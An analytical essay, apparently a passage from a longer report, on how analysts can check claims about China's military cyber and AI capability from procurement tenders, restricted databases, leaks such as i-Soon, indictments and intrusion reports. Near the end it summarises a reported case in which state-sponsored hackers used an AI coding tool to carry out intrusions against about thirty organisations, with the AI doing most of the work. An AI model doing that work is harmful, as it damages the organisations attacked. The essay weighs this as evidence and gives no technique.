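The errors may also concentrate in the terms that matter most. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) compared three commercial models' translations of ancient Greek medical and philosophical writing with expert judgment. Serious mistakes clustered around technical terms that are rare in surviving Greek texts, and readers who didn't know Greek could miss them because the English was fluent. Models are trained on far more Chinese than ancient Greek, but a PLA unit's name for a new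 system may be just as rare in their training data.

The same study suggests a simple remedy: look up how often each term occurs in a large collection of texts and send the rarest to a specialist. This could work well for the names of PLA projects and equipment, but it would not flag 智能 or 渗透 because both are very common.

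## How can a claim drawn from these documents be checked?

The simplest way to check a surprising number or a doubtful translation is to read the original document, but outsiders can't do that for the largest collection of PLA tenders. Probasco and colleagues quote many notices without citing any of them, because the notices have gone offline and the researchers consider them sensitive. They invite readers with questions to contact them. Haver, of Recorded Future's research division, Insikt Group, cites procurement records only as documents that the group holds. Haver counted three likely cases of the PLA or the defence industry buying or seeking generative AI for intelligence work, and fifteen more that were plausible but unconfirmed. Readers can't tell whether another analyst would have classified the cases the same way.

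Patents are easier to check because Haver links each application to a public record, so anyone can see that the study gives two different months for OSRAC's military language model.

Researchers have a decent reason to withhold their sources, since officials may remove documents that foreigners cite. *The Increasing Challenge of Obtaining Information from Xi's China* (Brussee and von Carnap, 2024) says that at least three local governments in Xinjiang took down reports containing local population figures, and reposted them without the sensitive sections, after foreign researchers had used the figures as evidence of human rights violations. CSET's notices are already offline, so withholding sources can't preserve them, but it may protect whatever method the researchers use to collect new ones.

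CSET could make its work easier to check without publishing everything. It could print the Chinese wording of the passages its arguments depend on. Two lines from the Anhui notice might settle most of the argument about "intelligent attack". It could also let an outside specialist read a random sample of 200 notices and publish an error rate.

### Closed databases

Analysts can sometimes check a tender against other Chinese records, such as company registers, lawsuits and academic papers. Most of the known restrictions on foreign access to these records date from 2022 and 2023.

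Wind, China's main financial data provider, began widening its restrictions in September 2022. Reuters' *China's top financial data provider restricts offshore access due to new rules* (2023) reports that users abroad lost access to companies' shareholding structures and their ultimate controllers' names. Qichacha, a company register that US government reports had relied on, started asking for a Chinese phone number in April 2023, according to The China Project's *Cut off from China's data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty* (2023). Such numbers are hard to get from abroad because they are tied to identity cards.

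On April 1, 2023, the academic portal CNKI closed its theses, conference papers and statistical yearbooks to foreign users. Times Higher Education's *China block on foreign access to journal portal 'damages knowledge'* (2023) puts CNKI's share of Chinese scholarly publications at more than 90 per cent. The Wall Street Journal's *China Locks Information on the Country Inside a Black Box* reports that patents and procurement documents are also restricted.

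These restrictions affect the kind of work that linked i-Soon to known hacking groups, since Recorded Future relied partly on company records to make that link. Bellingcat's *China-related resources*, a guide for online investigators, describes a company database that still shows users abroad a firm's name and registration code but requires a Chinese mobile number to see who owns it.

Court records have become scarcer for everyone, including people in China. Brussee and von Carnap found that the number of judgments published online fell by 63 per cent between 2020 and 2022. Even in 2017, courts published only about half of their cases. A lawsuit over a software contract was an early clue that i-Soon did business with Chengdu 404. If an analyst searches for a similar dispute today and finds nothing, that is very weak evidence that none took place.

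Many government websites don't load abroad either. In *Conceptualizing the reverse great firewall*, Brussee (2026) tested all 13,508 official Chinese government sites through connections in 14 countries. More than half were inaccessible from abroad, but only about 10 per cent were deliberately blocking foreign users. Most of the other failures came from poor network connections and badly maintained sites. Brussee and von Carnap had earlier found deliberate blocking on 3 per cent of 517 popular government sites. That test left out thousands of small local sites, so the higher figure doesn't necessarily mean that blocking has tripled.

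Officials have explained some of their reasons. In 2018 an article on the website of China's state secrets agency warned about foreign open-source intelligence, which draws conclusions from public material. In 2022 the State Council, China's cabinet, told government bodies to prevent secrets from leaking through "data aggregation". In other words, officials worry that somebody will collect thousands of harmless documents and learn a secret from the whole set, which is roughly what CSET did with the tenders.

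A missing document isn't proof of censorship. Brussee and von Carnap tested 3,863 links to documents from 2021 and found that 22 per cent no longer worked two years later. A working website had removed the document in only 2 per cent of cases. The other failures came from redesigned or unreachable websites. The PLA may have deleted its old tenders because they were sensitive, or it may just delete notices when bidding ends.

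Some access has also survived or returned. Bloomberg (2023) contacted more than ten Wind users abroad, who could still get everything except the company register. Shen, in *Chinese corporate data provider Qichacha to launch overseas platform after Beijing approval*, reported that Qichacha later obtained official approval to offer a version for foreign users.

### Could the documents be fakes?

Haver warns that Chinese counterintelligence could use generative AI to produce convincing fakes and mislead foreign analysts. There seems to be no publicly known case of an AI-made Chinese tender, patent or leak that did this. Haver's evidence is indirect and doesn't show that anyone in China has faked documents this way. Covert Chinese networks have used generative AI in online influence campaigns, and PLA researchers worry that other countries will use AI-made fakes to fool them. In November 2023,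 researchers at the Academy of Military Science warned that China's rivals might create fake technical documents.

Before language models could imitate official documents, the American journalist Bill Gertz published what appeared to be a secret Chinese Communist Party document about North Korea. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, gave several reasons to doubt it. The document had the wrong kind of label, its language didn't match the Party's style, and the Party rarely puts changes in foreign policy on paper. A language model given enough genuine examples could now get the label and style right, so those two tests will catch fewer forgeries, but knowing what the Party tends not to write down would still help.

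A fake tender would be awkward to publish because real companies would see it on the official platform and spend money preparing bids. A fake award notice would need a company willing to pose as the winner. Officials can mislead foreigners more easily by choosing which genuine documents to leave online. Brussee and von Carnap expect this selection to be the main problem, and describe the result as a more "curated" information space.

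### How analysts authenticate a leak

Analysts judge a leak by how hard it would have been to forge. The experts who examined the Expedition Cloud files for The Record had high confidence in them because of the volume, complexity and variety of the technical documents. The files also included source code, and forging working software takes much of the work of building the real thing.

A language model can now write thousands of consistent pages, and the code to go with them, in a few days. The volume of a leak is therefore weaker evidence that it is genuine today than it was for the i-Soon files in 2024.

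Matches with attacks that investigators have already seen are stronger evidence, particularly if the investigators never published the details. According to Krebs on Security, the researcher Will Thomas connected an address in the i-Soon files to Citizen Lab's report on attacks against Tibetans. That report was public, so a careful forger could have copied the connection from it. The Nepal Telecom match that Recorded Future found would have been much harder to fake.

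i-Soon's employees provided another kind of confirmation. Two of them told reporters that the company and the Chinese police were investigating how the files got out, according to AP's *Leaked hacking files show Chinese spying on citizens and foreigners alike*. A company whose files were invented would have no leak to investigate.

In March 2025, American prosecutors announced charges against eight i-Soon employees and two police officers over the company's hacking, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *10 Chinese Nationals Charged With Large-Scale Hacking Of U.S. And International Victims*. The indictment alleges that i-Soon charged between $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. The indictment supports the leaked i-Soon files, but the prosecutors may have used those files, in which case the two sources are only partly independent.

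Fewer checks have confirmed the Expedition Cloud files. CyberPeace didn't respond to The Record's questions, and no indictment seems to have followed. The evidence that the files are authentic comes mostly from their contents and from how they came to light, though NetAskari added some support by finding computers still running at addresses in the documents.

A genuine leak can also contain a few altered pages. HarfangLab considered whether somebody had removed or doctored individual i-Soon documents and saw no sign of it, but acknowledged that such changes would be hard to detect. If one of the roughly 570 files had been planted, an analyst who checked 50 at random would have about a 9 per cent chance of including it. An analyst whose argument depends on one page therefore has to check that page specifically.

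An unaltered document can still contain false claims. The Department of Justice notes that i-Soon "touted" a "zero-day vulnerability arsenal", meaning a stock of software flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about and so haven't fixed. But HarfangLab went through i-Soon's catalogue and called the absence of such flaws a glaring gap. Checking the document's authenticity would not reveal this conflict, because i-Soon really did make the claim.

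### What leaves no documents

A single system requested in a tender is often weaker than the documents suggest. Drawing the same conclusion about China's cyber AI as a whole could easily be wrong, because some of the most useful work never appears in a tender, patent or leak.

The classified notices in CSET's 2020 collection show that the PLA buys some things in secret. Its researchers also build tools themselves. In June 2024, researchers from two institutes of the Academy of Military Science and two civilian universities published a paper on a military intelligence model they had built from Meta's Llama 13B, which anyone can download. Outsiders know about the model only because of that paper. A hacking unit that built a tool from DeepSeek in the same way would have little reason to publish.

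Tenders can also lag behind use. The Chinese company TRS sells software for analysing public information, and its customers include the PLA's National Defense University. Its annual report for 2024 dates its adoption of a DeepSeek model to April of that year, about ten months before the name first appeared in the military procurement records that Haver found. An analyst who relied on tenders would have been that late in noticing that a military supplier used DeepSeek. (TRS published the report when DeepSeek was already famous, so it had some reason to exaggerate how early it started.)

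Expedition Cloud seems to have been built without a public tender, or at least without one that outsiders have found. Analysts could estimate how much they are missing by listing the systems they know about from leaks, indictments or intrusions and checking how many had appeared in a public notice.

Finding no public tender for a single system is weak evidence of how many systems leave one. If half of all systems leave a public tender, the chance of finding none for Expedition Cloud is 50 per cent, and if only a tenth do, it is 90 per cent. The likelihood ratio is 1.8 in favour of the lower rate. If analysts found no tender for any of ten such systems, the ratio would be 0.9¹⁰ divided by 0.5¹⁰, or about 357. That would practically rule out the higher rate, provided that the ten were typical and the cases independent. Nobody seems to have published a list of such systems that records whether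 each left a tender, although it would be more useful than another count of tenders.

Brussee and von Carnap used gaps in serial numbers to measure how many policy documents the State Council withholds. If numbers 5 and 7 are public and 6 isn't, outsiders know that one is missing. The share published fell from 88 per cent in 2015 to 68 per cent in 2022. PLA notices usually carry project numbers too. If a unit numbers all its purchases in one sequence, the gaps would show roughly how many it never advertised. The method would fail if the unit numbers its secret purchases separately.

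### Evidence from actual operations

Reports on intrusions come closest to showing capability as defined here, because the hackers got past a real defence. In July 2025 Microsoft reported that two groups it attributes to the Chinese state, Linen Typhoon and Violet Typhoon, were attacking organisations through flaws in SharePoint, its document-sharing software. The attempts had begun by July 7, a day before Microsoft released its first fixes.

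Forensic reports can be good evidence of skilled and fast hacking, but they don't show whether AI helped. If the attackers used a language model on their own computers to write the attack, the finished program may look the same as one written by hand. The reports also leave out intrusions that nobody noticed, which are probably the most skilled.

Discovering a new flaw can also be evidence of skill, but it is easy to credit the wrong people. A Vietnamese researcher had demonstrated the original SharePoint flaws at a contest in Berlin that May. Microsoft later looked into whether details had leaked from its programme for warning security companies about flaws before it fixes them. The attackers' speed could therefore reflect AI, ordinary talent or advance information.

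Public records of software flaws could also make Chinese researchers look less productive than they are. HarfangLab assumes that flaws reported to China's national vulnerability database, like those found at the Tianfu Cup, go to the police. The public may learn of them late or never.

Companies that run AI models can see what a hacker asked the model to do, which forensic investigators usually can't. In November 2025 the American company Anthropic reported that hackers had used its coding tool, Claude Code, against about thirty organisations and had broken into a few. Anthropic had high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the hackers. It estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work and that people stepped in at four to six decision points in each campaign. The AI's output also included made-up information and sometimes passwords that didn't work.

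If Anthropic is right about who the hackers were, this case is far better evidence of Chinese cyber AI capability than any tender. It also shows how incomplete the documents are, because the PLA's cyber range tenders specify Chinese models and these hackers used an American one. The hackers may have no connection with the PLA, since the MSS and its contractors also hack.

Anthropic's report also has weaknesses. The company didn't name the victims or publish the technical traces that would let others confirm who was responsible, so outsiders have much the same problem as with CSET's tenders. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that its models are powerful and that it watches for misuse. It can observe only the use of its own models, so a unit that runs DeepSeek on its own servers will never appear in such a report. Cases like the DeepSeek user that Unit 42 described are therefore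 a valuable complement.

Contests can measure performance directly because the organisers know the right answers. In August 2025 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of a contest in which AI systems had to find and repair flaws in widely used software. The finalists' systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and 18 real ones. A score like that for a PLA team would be much stronger evidence than a tender, although finding flaws in code is easier than breaking into a network whose owner is watching. But Chinese researchers have largely stayed away from foreign hacking contests since 2018, when their government discouraged them from taking part, so their absence from the results is not evidence of weakness.

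Job advertisements are more useful for identifying organisations than for judging their capability. In January 2020 an anonymous group called Intrusion Truth used them to identify suspicious technology companies on the island of Hainan. In July 2021 American prosecutors described one of these companies, Hainan Xiandun, as a front for the local state security department. An advertisement for engineers to maintain an AI attack tool would suggest that the tool already exists, while one for engineers to build it would, like a tender, suggest only that the employer wants it. Advertisements also won't reveal employers that can recruit quietly from a military university and so don't need to advertise.

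### Who is making the claim?

Almost everyone who publishes on this subject has some stake in the answer. Their claims may still be right, but knowing what that stake is helps readers decide which ones to check first.

Security companies' statements deserve extra weight when they admit uncertainty or play down a threat, because these companies sell protection and information about threats, and a frightening conclusion would have been better for business. Haver recommends that governments and AI developers keep monitoring Chinese military sources, a service Recorded Future provides, but also writes that it remains unclear how far the PLA will adopt generative AI for intelligence work and how well it will perform. HarfangLab, which sells security software, judged that early reports had exaggerated i-Soon's influence tools.

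Data companies have an interest in making their records look conclusive. WireScreen's *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026) uses more than 3,800 procurement records to argue that the PLA "continued acquiring" advanced chips. Tenders better support the more cautious account of the same research in The Wire China, WireScreen's sister publication, which wrote that export controls hadn't stopped the PLA from "trying" to get the chips.

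McFaul and Bresnick use the tenders to argue for chip controls, and judge that the risk of doing nothing far outweighs the cost to industry. Nvidia would lose sales under such controls, and its chief executive says that China doesn't need its chips to build its military.

Chinese officials deny that their government hacks anyone. Responding to a British accusation about Chinese companies, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said Beijing "stands against hacking" and fights it according to the law. After the i-Soon leak, a government spokesperson said China had "no links" to the activities described.

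A government would deny hacking whether or not it did it, so China's denial should hardly change anyone's mind. Prosecuting i-Soon's hackers would be better evidence for officials' claim that China punishes hacking, but no such case seems to have become public. i-Soon's employees did describe a police investigation, but it was into the leak.
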